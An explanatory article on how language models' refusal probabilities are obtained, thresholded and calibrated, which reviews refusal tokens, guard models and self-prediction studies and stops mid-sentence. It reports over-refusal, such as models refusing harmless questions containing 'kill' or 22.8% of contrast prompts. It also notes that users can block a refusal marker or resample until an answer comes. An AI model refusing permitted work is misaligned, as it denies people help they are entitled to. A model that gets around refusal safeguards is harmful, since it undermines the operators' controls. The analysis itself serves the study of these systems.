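# Calibration of a language model's refusal probability, and what it means for thresholds set by users

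## What is a refusal probability, and when is it calibrated?

A refusal probability is a number between 0 and 1 that a language model assigns to refusing a given request. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests, including those for instructions for crimes, those they cannot carry out (such as summarising a web page without access to the web), and questions too vague to answer. How often a model refuses largely depends on its training, but users want different refusal rates. For example, a homework helper for children should refuse more often than an assistant for a hospital's poisons desk. If the model outputs a refusal probability, a user can set a threshold above which it refuses, without retraining it.

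A user who sets the threshold at 0.8 will naturally assume that any request scoring above it has at least an 80% chance of deserving a refusal. Whether this is true depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Before each token the model computes a score, the logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers. To turn them into probabilities the model applies the softmax function, which Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, give for logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ as

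$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the only two candidates are special tokens, [refuse] and [respond], with logits 2.0 and 0.5. Then $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and the probability of [refuse] is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. The probability depends only on the difference between the logits, so 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 0.82. A difference of 5 gives 0.993.

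The model then either draws the next token at random with these probabilities or always takes the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. Before the softmax, the model divides all the logits by a constant called the temperature. At temperature 2, the difference of 1.5 shrinks to 0.75 and the probability of [refuse] falls from 0.82 to 0.68, so [refuse] is still the more likely token.

### Four ways to obtain a refusal probability

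The two-token example resembles the method in *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), which trains a model to write [refuse] or [respond] before its reply and uses the softmax probability of [refuse] as the score. Getting the score takes little compute because it is available before the model writes the reply. For the same reason, the score can't account for what the model writes next, and a model can write [refuse] and then answer anyway. The method also requires a model trained to use the tokens.

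Models without such tokens still have habitual ways of beginning a refusal. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, draw up a list $S$ of these openings, among them "I apologize" and "It is not ethical", and add up the probabilities that the model will produce each one in response to a request $x$:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S} \; \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

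Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of an opening and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before it. The sum misses refusals whose wording is not on the list, and it includes replies that open with an apology and then help. It can also count the same reply twice. If the list contains both "I'm sorry" and "I'm sorry, but I cannot", any reply that starts with the longer phrase contributes to both terms. A raised sum also does not mean that refusals occur. While Lu and colleagues were fine-tuning a small model for safety, its refusal probability on ordinary prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle stages. Under greedy decoding, a probability that low may never produce a refusal.

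Sending the model the same request many times and counting the share of replies that are refusals avoids the problem of wording. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses 100 samples per question at temperature 1. Of the four methods, only this one checks whether the model's finished replies are refusals, but it takes a lot of compute. Even with 100 samples, the standard error is 0.05 when the true refusal rate is one half.

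The count also depends on settings unrelated to the request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed. Depending on the model, the label varied across the 20 runs for between 18% and 28% of the prompts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed between seeds on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1. The labels also depend on who or what assigns them. When Larsen had two different models judge Llama's replies, the overall share of prompts with changing labels was 32% under one judge and 27% under the other. Partial replies are especially hard to label. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial replies and three full ones, so its refusal probability is 0.50 if partial replies count as compliance and 0.85 if they count as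 refusals.

The last method brings in a guard model, a separate model that labels requests or replies as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the guard's logits for the two label words and apply the softmax to those two alone:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

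This step, renormalisation, discards the probability the guard gave to other tokens. If "unsafe" had 0.03, "safe" had 0.01 and other tokens had the remaining 0.96, the result would be a confident-looking 0.75. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) skips the step and uses the probability of the label the guard wrote, subtracting it from 1 if the label was "safe". The two versions agree when the label words hold nearly all the probability. Either way, the score describes the guard's verdict and doesn't indicate what the chat model would do. It also covers only safety, so a request that deserves a refusal only because it is impossible to fulfil should be scored as safe.

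### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

However the refusal probability is obtained, the model refuses if it exceeds $T$, so raising $T$ produces fewer refusals. Jain and colleagues illustrate this by asking their model when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". At a low threshold, the model rejects the false premise and names H. G. Wells as the author, but at a high threshold it replies that Orwell wrote the book in 1952.

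A model makes a wrong refusal, or false positive, when it refuses a request it should have answered, and a missed refusal, or false negative, when it answers a request it should have refused. The true positive rate, or recall, is how often the model refuses requests it should refuse, and the false positive rate is how often it refuses requests it should answer. Precision is the share of refusals that are correct.

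Chu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, on 665 Taiwanese prompts, of which 133 were unsafe and 532 were safe. The guard flagged 75 of the unsafe prompts, missed the other 58, and flagged 14 of the safe ones. Its true positive rate is 75/133, or 0.56, and its false positive rate is 14/532, or 0.026. Of its 89 flags, 75 were correct, a precision of 0.84.

The F1 score combines precision and recall in one figure. With TP for correct refusals, FP for wrong refusals and FN for missed ones,

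$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 150/222, or 0.68. After Chu and colleagues trained the guard further on local data, its F1 rose to 0.965 and its false positive rate fell to 0.002. F1 weights false positives and false negatives equally and ignores harmless prompts that are correctly answered. Adding a thousand such prompts would lower the false positive rate without changing F1.

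### Calibration and its measurement

All of these rates judge decisions after someone has fixed a threshold. Calibration concerns the score itself. Let $s(X)$ be the score for a request $X$, and let $Y = 1$ if the request calls for refusal and 0 if not. In the definition that Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, use for two classes, the score is calibrated if, for every value $s$ between 0 and 1,

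$$P(Y = 1 \mid s(X) = s) = s$$

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Fifteen of them gave a 40% to 49% chance of rain, and it rained after eight of those (53%), so the forecaster's probabilities were a little low in that range.

Calibration cannot be judged from a single case. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a score of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not. If ten cases each score 0.7 and seven turn out positive, the scores are perfectly calibrated. Since real scores seldom repeat exactly, evaluators sort them into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of positives there. A reliability diagram plots the share of positives on the vertical axis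 against the average score on the horizontal axis. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \bar{y}(B_m) - \bar{s}(B_m) \bigr|$$

There are $M$ bins and $N$ cases. $|B_m|$ is the number of cases in bin $m$, $\bar{y}(B_m)$ is the share of those cases that are positive, and $\bar{s}(B_m)$ is the average score of all cases in the bin. Here are ten invented prompts, under a simple policy of not helping anyone harm others.

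| Prompt | Refusal probability | Refusal warranted? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to build a pipe bomb | 0.8 | yes |
| Write an anonymous threat to my neighbour | 0.8 | yes |
| How do I shoot a wedding in low light? | 0.8 | no |
| Get me into my ex-partner's email | 0.6 | yes |
| How was the Gunpowder Plot meant to work? | 0.6 | no |
| Write a murder scene for my crime novel | 0.6 | no |
| How do locksmiths open a door without a key? | 0.4 | no |
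| How much paracetamol is dangerous for a child? | 0.4 | no |
| How do vaccines work? | 0.2 | no |
| Suggest a name for my cat | 0.2 | no |

There are only four different scores, so each can serve as its own bin. At 0.8, two of three refusals are warranted, a gap of 0.13. At 0.6 it is one of three, a gap of 0.27. At 0.4 and 0.2 none is warranted, and the gaps are 0.4 and 0.2. Weighting by the number of prompts gives

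$$\text{ECE} = \frac{3(0.133) + 3(0.267) + 2(0.4) + 2(0.2)}{10} = 0.24$$

Every gap here runs the same way. The average score is 0.54, while only three of the ten prompts call for refusal.

ECE depends on the choice of bins, and errors of opposite sign cancel inside a wide bin. A low ECE also doesn't make a score useful. Giving all ten prompts a score of 0.3, the overall share of warranted refusals, would produce an ECE of zero, but any threshold would then result in refusing all ten or none.

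### Ranking ability

The constant score fails because it gives the bomb request and the cat request the same value. Ranking ability is how well a score places requests that need refusal above those that do not, whatever values it takes. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen request that needs refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen one that does not, with ties counting half. The ten prompts form 21 such pairs, and the model's score gets 18 points out of 21, an AUROC of about 0.86.

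Squaring every score turns 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 into 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. The order is the same, so the AUROC stays at 0.86, but the ECE drops from 0.24 to 0.056. Any change that preserves the order of the scores can improve or worsen calibration without changing the AUROC.

Squaring the scores does change the results at a fixed threshold. With $T = 0.5$, the original scores lead to six refusals, three of them wrong, and no missed refusals. The squared scores lead to three refusals, one of them wrong, and one missed refusal. A user would notice this difference immediately, although F1 is 0.67 in both cases.

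Real models can also be good at telling which requests they will refuse but poorly calibrated. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to predict whether they would refuse a request and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. Gondil measured how well the predictions separated refusals from other responses with $d'$, a statistic from signal detection theory that rises as correct predictions of refusal outpace false alarms. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same $d'$, at 3.29 and 3.25, but Llama's calibration error was 0.216 and Claude's was 0.017. Llama predicted refusal far too often, and only 80.0% of its predictions were correct, compared with 95.7% of Claude's.

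### Confidence in the label, or in refusal

Gondil's calibration errors are based on the model's confidence in whichever answer it predicted, yes or no. Liu and colleagues evaluate guard models in the same way, using each guard's confidence in the label it chose. Both measure confidence calibration, which is a weaker property than the one defined above.

The ten prompts show how much weaker confidence calibration is than calibration of the refusal probability. If the model chooses "refuse" above 0.5 and "answer" below it, and its confidence is the probability of the label it chose, then a refusal probability of 0.2 becomes a confidence of 0.8 in answering. Five prompts have confidence 0.8 (the three at the top of the table and the two at the bottom), and four of those five labels are right. The other five have confidence 0.6, and three of those labels are right. The calibration error for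 confidence is therefore zero, although the ECE for refusal on the same scores was 0.24. Refusals are right less often than their confidence implies and answers are right more often, and the two differences cancel when refusals and answers are pooled.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021) construct a more extreme example in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*. A classifier reports 0.6 for everything and is right 20% of the time when it predicts one class and always when it predicts the other. Its average accuracy is 60%, so the confidence error is zero, yet each class is off by 0.4. On an image classifier, they found that taking the predicted class into account often doubled or tripled the measured error. Calibration of the refusal class guarantees calibration of confidence, but the reverse does not hold. The ten prompts are therefore a counterexample to the claim by Silva Filho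 and colleagues that the competing definitions are equivalent when there are only two classes. Later in their survey, Silva Filho and colleagues note that the two error measures differ even then.

Reporting refusals and answers separately helps somewhat. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions that cannot be answered from the documents supplied, reports errors in stated confidence of 0.226 to 0.519 on refusals and 0.406 to 0.580 on answers. But a threshold applies to the refusal probability of every request, including those the model would have answered by default. Vasilev and D'yakonov observe that in a two-class confidence diagram, the bins below 0.5 are empty. A user who wants a cautious model and sets $T$ at 0.1 therefore needs calibration of the refusal class, because such a diagram groups refusal probabilities near 0.1 with those near 0.9.

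### Calibrated to what?

The definition of calibration does not specify what $Y$ stands for. In the table it stood for warranted refusal, but the same score can be checked against two other outcomes, and it may be calibrated for one outcome but not another.

$Y$ can be whether the model emits the [refuse] token. If the model samples at temperature 1 with no other restrictions, [refuse] appears at exactly the rate given by its softmax probability, so that probability is automatically calibrated. Under greedy decoding it is not, because a token with probability 0.6 appears every time.

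$Y$ can also be the model's behaviour, meaning whether its reply is a refusal. Jain and colleagues measured the error against both tokens and replies, and found it more than twice as large against replies. Measuring behaviour requires defining what counts as a refusal. In Gondil's main analysis, which counts partial refusals as refusals, GPT-5.2 correctly predicts its own behaviour 88.9% of the time. The figure is 56.8% when only full refusals count.

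$Y$ can also be whether refusal is warranted under the standard in force, such as a written policy or a panel's judgement. A user setting a threshold usually has this target in mind, but a score can be calibrated to the other two targets without being calibrated to this one. Lu and colleagues give "How to kill a python process" as an example of a harmless request that sounds dangerous. Suppose a model gives [refuse] a probability of 0.95 on every harmless programming question that contains the word "kill", writes the token 95% of the time, and refuses whenever it has written it. On those questions, the score is perfectly calibrated to the token and to the model's behaviour, but refusal is warranted on none of them.

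## Does a refusal token's probability predict what the model will do?

A refusal token's probability usually predicts what the model will do. When Jain and colleagues compared the token their model wrote with the reply that followed, the two agreed about 95% of the time. But a threshold changes only the token, so its effect is limited when the model writes [respond] and then refuses anyway, as it sometimes does.

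### From a forum post to a trained model

The idea is older than their paper. In *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, William_S (2023) described how developers trained chat models to refuse by showing them inappropriate requests followed by elaborate apologies. William_S proposed that the model write a special marker before the apology. Software would remove the marker before the user saw the reply and would prevent users from typing it. If the marker consisted of several tokens, its probability would be the product of the tokens' probabilities.

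One advantage of refusing whenever the refusal token's probability exceeds a cutoff is that the outcome no longer depends on random sampling. With sampling, a model that refuses a request with probability 0.99 still complies once in a hundred attempts on average, and someone who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A cutoff below 0.99 would make it refuse every time. An operator could also look for requests that the model answered despite a high refusal probability, or block the token for trusted users and for red-teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave.

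The drawback is that anyone with unfiltered access to the model could block the marker too. William_S suggested training the model to refuse some requests even when it has not written the marker, and noted that the marker's probability would then be only a lower bound on the probability of refusal. To see why, let $p$ be the probability of the marker:

$$P(\text{refusal}) = p \cdot P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{marker}) + (1-p) \cdot P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{no marker})$$

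If the model always refuses after the marker, the first term equals $p$, and refusals without the marker add to it. The commenter eva_ doubted that the probability was a very meaningful measure, since users could so easily get around refusals by rewording their requests, but still thought it useful to tell users when a model's trained tendency to refuse had been triggered.

Jain and colleagues (preprint December 2024, COLM conference 2025) built and tested a model of this kind. They fine-tuned Meta's small open model Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations and CoCoNot, a public dataset of requests that a model should not simply comply with. These include dangerous requests, incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, tasks the model cannot do, and questions that treat the model as a person. CoCoNot also includes contrast prompts, which are harmless requests that closely resemble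 the ones a model should refuse. The weights of the version with a single refusal token are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so anyone can run it and read the token's probability.

In the training data, [refuse] precedes every reply that is a refusal and [respond] precedes every other reply. The model learns to predict these tokens in the same way as any others. Suppose it cannot tell the requests in some group apart, and a share $q$ of them carry [refuse]. If the model gives [refuse] the probability $p$ for all of them, its average training loss on that token is

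$$L(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The loss is smallest when $p = q$, so for a group in which 30% of the training requests carry [refuse], the best probability is 0.3. If the training labels are right and users' requests resemble the training data, a model at this optimum would give each request the probability that refusal is warranted. This is the best reason to hope that the score measures the need for refusal, but it has to be tested because fine-tuning does not guarantee that a model reaches the optimum.

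### One threshold or several

With a single refusal token, the model writes [refuse] if its probability exceeds $T$ and [respond] otherwise. If no other token has a noticeable probability, this is the same as comparing the difference between the two logits with a fixed number:

$$z_{\text{refuse}} - z_{\text{respond}} > \ln \frac{T}{1-T}$$

At $T = 0.5$ the right-hand side is zero, and the rule reproduces greedy decoding. At $T = 0.1$ it is about −2.2, so the model refuses even when the logit for [refuse] is up to 2.2 below the logit for [respond]. If the gap is larger, the model still responds.

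Jain and colleagues also trained a version with a separate refusal token for each category, which lets a developer be strict about dangerous requests and lenient about incomplete ones. William_S had suggested something similar, with one marker for requests that are merely offensive, such as requests for racist jokes, and another for those that could cause serious harm, such as requests for bomb instructions. The model would refuse if the probability of the "offensive" marker exceeded 50% or the probability of the "serious harm" marker exceeded 1%. Such a low cutoff is useful only if the model's probabilities are accurate enough to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance.

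A user's threshold $T$ can apply to each category token's probability separately or to the sum of those probabilities. Suppose that, for the request "What should I add to make it stronger?", the model gives 0.25 to the token for incomplete requests, 0.20 to the token for dangerous ones and 0.55 to [respond]. At $T = 0.4$, neither category token triggers a refusal by itself, but their sum of 0.45 does. The sum suits a user who wants the model to refuse whenever a request probably has some problem, while individual thresholds suit a user who cares about one category more than the others.

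Separate control of different kinds of refusal assumes that they can vary independently, and there is some evidence against this. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines 11 sets of refusals and computes a direction for each in the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it produces its output. The directions differ considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (identical directions would score 1) and some pairs close to perpendicular. But steering, which pushes the activations along a chosen direction, had much the same effect with any of them, and refusals and wrong refusals rose or fell together. The paper's explanation is that all the categories share a core of internal features, while the features specific to a category mainly shape the style of the refusal.

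Category tokens may partly avoid this problem. Steering makes the model more likely to refuse any request, whereas a threshold on the token for dangerous requests affects only requests where the model gives that token a noticeable probability. Within a category, though, lowering the threshold still leads to fewer missed refusals but more wrong ones.

### How much the threshold changes

On the CoCoNot test prompts, setting $T = 0.1$ for two of the category tokens raised the model's F1 from 0.935 to 0.946. That looks tiny, but F1 values near 1 compress differences. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives the number of errors per correct refusal:

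$$\frac{FP + FN}{TP} = 2\left(\frac{1}{F_1} - 1\right)$$

By this measure, the model went from about 14 errors per 100 correct refusals to about 11 without retraining. The gain means many requests with scores between 0.1 and 0.5 needed to be refused.

A low threshold can also make the model refuse requests it should answer. With a single refusal token and $T = 0.1$, the model refused 22.8% of the contrast prompts, all of which it should have answered. These prompts are deliberately hard, so the rate on everyday requests would probably be much lower, but a hospital or a locksmith's shop might receive requests like them all day.

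Including contrast prompts in the training data reduced wrong refusals. Without them, a model can fit its training data fairly well by giving [refuse] a high probability whenever a request contains an alarming word, because few ordinary conversations contain such words. Contrast prompts pair the same words with [respond], so the model has to use the rest of the sentence. Adjusting the threshold cannot replace this training, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If "How do I kill a process?" scores higher than a carefully worded request for poison, any $T$ that allows the first also allows the second.

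The threshold gave much weaker control in a test of temporal questions, where the model should refuse questions about events too recent for it to know about. Even at the most permissive settings, the false positive rate (the share of answerable questions the model refused) stayed at about 0.35. One possible cause is that the model gives some answerable questions a refusal probability so close to 1 that no practical threshold lies above it. Another is that it writes [respond] and then declines in its own words, which even $T = 1$ would not prevent.

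### When the reply contradicts the token

Jain and colleagues counted how often the model's replies matched its tokens:

| Token written | Reply was a refusal | Reply was an answer | Share contradicting the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| [refuse] | 1,019 | 29 | 2.8% |
| [respond] | 46 | 277 | 14.2% |

Of 1,371 replies, 1,296 agreed with the token. Most of the test prompts led to refusals, so this figure mainly reflects how reliable [refuse] is. The [respond] token is less reliable, and about one in seven of the replies that followed it contradicted it. A user who raises $T$ to get fewer refusals is relying on [respond].

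Some of the contradictions are replies that begin with a disclaimer and then answer. Asked for its favourite film, a model may explain that language models don't watch films, then recommend *Casablanca*. This reply counts as a contradiction if the model wrote [refuse] first and the labeller calls it an answer, or if the model wrote [respond] and the labeller calls it a refusal. The training data encourages such replies, because many CoCoNot requests are best handled by correcting a misunderstanding and then helping as far as possible. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from forcing mixed replies into one of two classes, and the model's behaviour may be more consistent than it appears in the table.

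Labelling cannot explain the result on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. When Jain and colleagues switched off the single refusal token, the model still refused 127 of the 200 unsafe prompts, or 63.5%. This is far more than the 14.2% in the table, which covers cases where the model wrote [respond] because it classified the request as acceptable. With the refusal token off, the model could not choose between the tokens, and its reply still depended on the request.

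The effect of the token varies with the request. If the model gives a clearly unsafe request a refusal probability of 0.9 and a user sets $T$ at 0.95, the model writes [respond] but may well refuse anyway. This is good for safety, and it is the fallback William_S wanted for cases where someone disables the marker. It also means the refusal probability can be well below the actual chance of a refusal, especially for the requests most likely to warrant one.

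The lower bound is not strict either. Since 2.8% of replies after [refuse] were answers, a request with a refusal probability of 0.99 could have a slightly lower chance of actually being refused.

### Three calibration errors, none of them about need

The counts show whether replies match tokens, but not whether the probabilities are accurate. To measure accuracy, Jain and colleagues report three versions of the expected calibration error, before and after raising the temperature to 2 (temperature scaling). The errors fell from 0.12 to 0.11, from 0.27 to 0.23 and from 0.13 to 0.08. This suggests that the original probabilities were too extreme, although only the last error fell by much.

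The largest error, 0.27, is for the comparison with the model's replies, and it exceeds the other two by at least 0.14. Changing the outcome for a share $d$ of the cases can change the ECE by at most $d$, if the cases and bins stay the same. In the table above, the share of replies that contradict their tokens is 75/1,371, or 0.055. Contradictions at that rate can explain less than half of the difference, so the rest must come from differences in the prompts or in how the errors were computed.

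Jain and colleagues present the refusal probability as a measure of how likely a refusal is to be necessary. But all three errors, as they describe them, compare the probability with what the model did, either the token it wrote or the reply it gave. A model could therefore have low values for all three errors even if it refused harmless programming questions because they contained the word "kill".

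Testing the claim would not have required new data. Calculating F1 requires labels for which prompts the model should have refused, and one could use the same labels to compute the calibration error with respect to whether refusal was needed. F1 does measure how well the model's decisions match those labels, but a model can make good decisions at $T = 0.1$ even if its refusal probabilities are far too low.

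The word "calibrate" may cause some confusion. In the title and introduction of *Refusal Tokens*, it mostly means adjusting a model's refusal rate to suit a user's requirements. The experiments support the claim that a threshold can do this, within the limits described above, but they do not establish that a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance that refusal is warranted.

### Does the model know so early?

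A token at the start of a reply can predict whether the model will refuse only if that outcome is largely determined before the model begins to write. Three papers from 2026 examine when the outcome is determined inside models without refusal tokens.

*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) monitors a medical model by putting its internal states into words, token by token. While the model was still reading, signs of concern about safety appeared for none of 20 harmless requests and for 11 of the 14 harmful ones it later refused, but also for all six harmful ones it later answered. Signs of refusal itself were largely absent until the model began its answer.

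The early signal therefore tracked whether a request was harmful (it appeared for 17 of 20 harmful requests and 0 of 20 harmless ones) but did not predict whether the model would refuse. These rates are rough because there were so few requests, but they suggest that a model can represent something like the need for refusal separately from the decision to refuse. A score based on the early signal would have overestimated how often this model refused, but it would have been a better guide to which requests the model should have refused.

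Refusals are harder to predict from the first token in reasoning models, because these models write out a long passage of thinking before they reply. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) trains a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state at the first token of its thinking, whether the final response will be a refusal. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on other responses, was between 0.763 and 0.878, where guessing would give 0.5. A classifier given only the text of that first token did far worse.

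*First Token Matters* (2026) suggests why the text is so little use. It tracks how a reasoning model ranks opening words at each of its layers, the successive stages of its computation. In the last few layers, words such as "Okay" and "Alright" rose towards the top while "Sorry" and "I" (the start of "I'm sorry") fell. The pattern was the same whether the model eventually refused a harmful request or answered it. For such a model, adding up the probabilities of typical refusal openings, as Lu and colleagues do, would produce low scores at the start of the thinking even when the model later refuses.

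These findings are moderately encouraging for refusal tokens. By the first token, a model's internal state contains a good deal of information about whether it will refuse, even if the word it writes doesn't show it. Training a model to write [refuse] or [respond] is one way to bring that information out. But the Llama 3 model that Jain and colleagues trained answers without reasoning in between, so its 95% agreement doesn't show how well a token would predict the response if several pages of thinking came between them.

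### Asking the model to predict its own refusals

A developer can also ask the model whether it would refuse, as Gondil did with two Claude models (Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and ranged from safe educational questions (Level 1) to clearly harmful demands (Level 5). Each came in an original wording and two paraphrases. The model predicted whether it would refuse, rated how harmful the request was, and then answered the request in a new conversation. An automated classifier labelled the replies.

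Gondil's experiment is a purer test of prediction than the token counts because it uses a new conversation, so the prediction cannot influence the reply. When a model writes [refuse], the token becomes part of the text it continues. The model has been trained to follow that token with a refusal, so the token helps cause the reply it predicts.

Gondil separates two ways in which predictions can go wrong. Let $H$ be the hit rate, the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and $F$ the false alarm rate, the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted refusal. The function $z$ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.975) \approx 1.96$. Then

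$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the predictions distinguish requests the model refuses from those it answers, and the criterion $c$ measures bias. A negative $c$ means the model predicts refusal too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a $d'$ of 3.25 and a $c$ of 0.33, which corresponds to predicting about 90% of its refusals and wrongly predicting refusal for 2.5% of the requests it answered. GPT-5.2 had a $d'$ of 2.40 and a $c$ of 0.18. It predicted about 85% of its refusals and wrongly predicted refusal for about 8% of the requests it answered.

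Sonnet 4 had the highest sensitivity, at 3.51, but it was biased towards predicting refusal ($c = -0.42$). It made 60 false predictions of refusal and missed only three actual refusals. Llama's bias was stronger, at −0.86, and it predicted refusal for 31% of the requests that it consistently answered. That is higher than the false alarm rate of about 22% implied by its criterion and reported $d'$ of 3.29. Llama may therefore be somewhat worse than its $d'$ suggests at telling requests it would refuse from those it would answer, though either rate shows a clear bias towards predicting refusal.

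#### Requests near the boundary

All four models did worse on requests that they sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Their sensitivity ($d'$) ranged from 0.5 to 2.1 on these requests, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 on clear cases. GPT-5.2's $d'$ was 1.78 for requests it consistently answered and 0.51 for those it usually answered.

Some of this drop follows from the design. A request counts as near the boundary if the model refused one or two of its three wordings, so a model that made the same prediction for all three could be right about two at most, or 67%. The two Claude models scored 75% to 79% on these requests, so their predictions must have reflected some of the differences in wording. GPT-5.2 scored 66% and 69%, about what it would have scored by always predicting its usual behaviour for each request. Llama scored 56% on requests it usually answered and 67% on those it usually refused.

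With one reply to each of three wordings, a request's refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so Gondil's finding that almost no request had a rate between 40% and 60% is weak evidence that models are rarely in real doubt about whether to refuse. Larsen ran each prompt 20 times and found that the label changed between runs for roughly a fifth to a quarter of harmful prompts, though in much smaller models.

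GPT-5.2 had 75 boundary requests out of 300, while the Claude models each had between 32 and 38. William_S had hoped that developers could train a model to give the same refusal probability to requests with the same meaning. Even large models from 2025 fell noticeably short of this goal.

#### Keeping only confident predictions

If a model's confidence is informative, a developer could act on its most confident predictions and send the rest to a person. The table shows the results of keeping only predictions with a confidence of 5. The last column is calculated from the other three.

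| Model | Accuracy, all predictions | Share with confidence 5 | Accuracy at confidence 5 | Accuracy below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 85.4% | 98.3% | about 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 65.2% | 96.4% | about 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 87.0% | 89.8% | about 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 79.1% | 76.3% | about 94% |

The method works well for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where sending about 15% of the requests to a person would leave errors on fewer than 2% of the others. It barely helps with GPT-5.2, which makes 80% of its errors at the highest confidence rating. Llama's predictions are right less often when it is most confident, so a developer who kept only its most confident predictions would do worse than one who ignored the ratings.

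The calibration errors follow the same pattern, at 0.017 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.048 for Sonnet 4, 0.095 for GPT-5.2 and 0.216 for Llama. The exact values depend on how ratings from 1 to 5 are converted into probabilities, but most of the error comes from the top rating. If a 5 means certainty, the gap between confidence and accuracy at that rating is about 2 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5, 10 for GPT-5.2 and 24 for Llama.

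Such ratings would give a coarse refusal probability. A yes-or-no prediction with five levels of confidence has only ten possible scores, and between 65% and 87% of the predictions get one of the two most extreme scores. A user would have at most a few useful thresholds to choose from, whereas a token's probability can in principle take any value between 0 and 1.

The measured accuracy of GPT-5.2 and the Claude models depends on whether partial refusals count, because these models often decline part of a request and help with the rest. When Gondil counted only full refusals, their accuracy fell by 15 to 32 percentage points. Llama, which tends to refuse outright or not at all, lost only 0.3 points and overtook GPT-5.2. The automated classifier adds further uncertainty. In a check of 100 replies, there was full agreement on clearly safe requests, but Gondil notes that people still need to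 formally evaluate replies near the boundary.

#### Which requests cause the errors

The models made the most errors in predicting their own behaviour at Level 4, the "likely harmful" requests, where they refused 57% of the time. They refused only 0.3% of the requests that Gondil had classed as borderline, at Level 3, so a prediction that they would answer was nearly always right. Claude Sonnet 4 mispredicted its behaviour on 20.7% of the Level 4 requests and 9.0% of the Level 3 ones.

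Accuracy also varied by topic, and the pattern differed between models. The Claude models were 98.9% to 100% accurate on hate speech, which was GPT-5.2's worst topic at 82.2%. Questions about weapons were hard for all four models. Gondil suggests this is because weapons come up in many legitimate contexts, such as history and chemistry, while developers' policies on hate speech are more explicit.

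Most errors at Level 4 were predictions that the model would refuse requests it then answered. Gondil attributes this to the models recognising these requests as harmful but needing more than that to refuse. The model's own harm rating was the best predictor of an error, although the correlation was modest (0.27). The medical model likewise registered concern about six harmful requests but answered them. If models should refuse Level 4 requests, many of the predictions that Gondil counts as errors were right about what the model should have done.

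## When is a refusal warranted, and can one probability express it?

Gondil could count how often models refused the Level 4 requests, but not how often they should have refused, because that depends on a standard, and the kind of standard depends on the reason for refusing. A model may have good reason to refuse when it doesn't know an answer, or when it knows how to make a nerve agent and is asked for instructions, but justifying these two refusals requires different evidence.

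### Grounds for refusal

In a survey of research on abstention, or declining to answer, Wen, Yao and colleagues, in *Know Your Limits* (2025), distinguish three grounds. The request may be unanswerable, the model may be too unsure of its answer, or answering may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. Each ground gets a score from 0 to 1: $a$ for how answerable the request is, $c$ for the model's confidence in its reply, and $h$ for how well the request and reply fit human values. A refusal function $r$ combines them:

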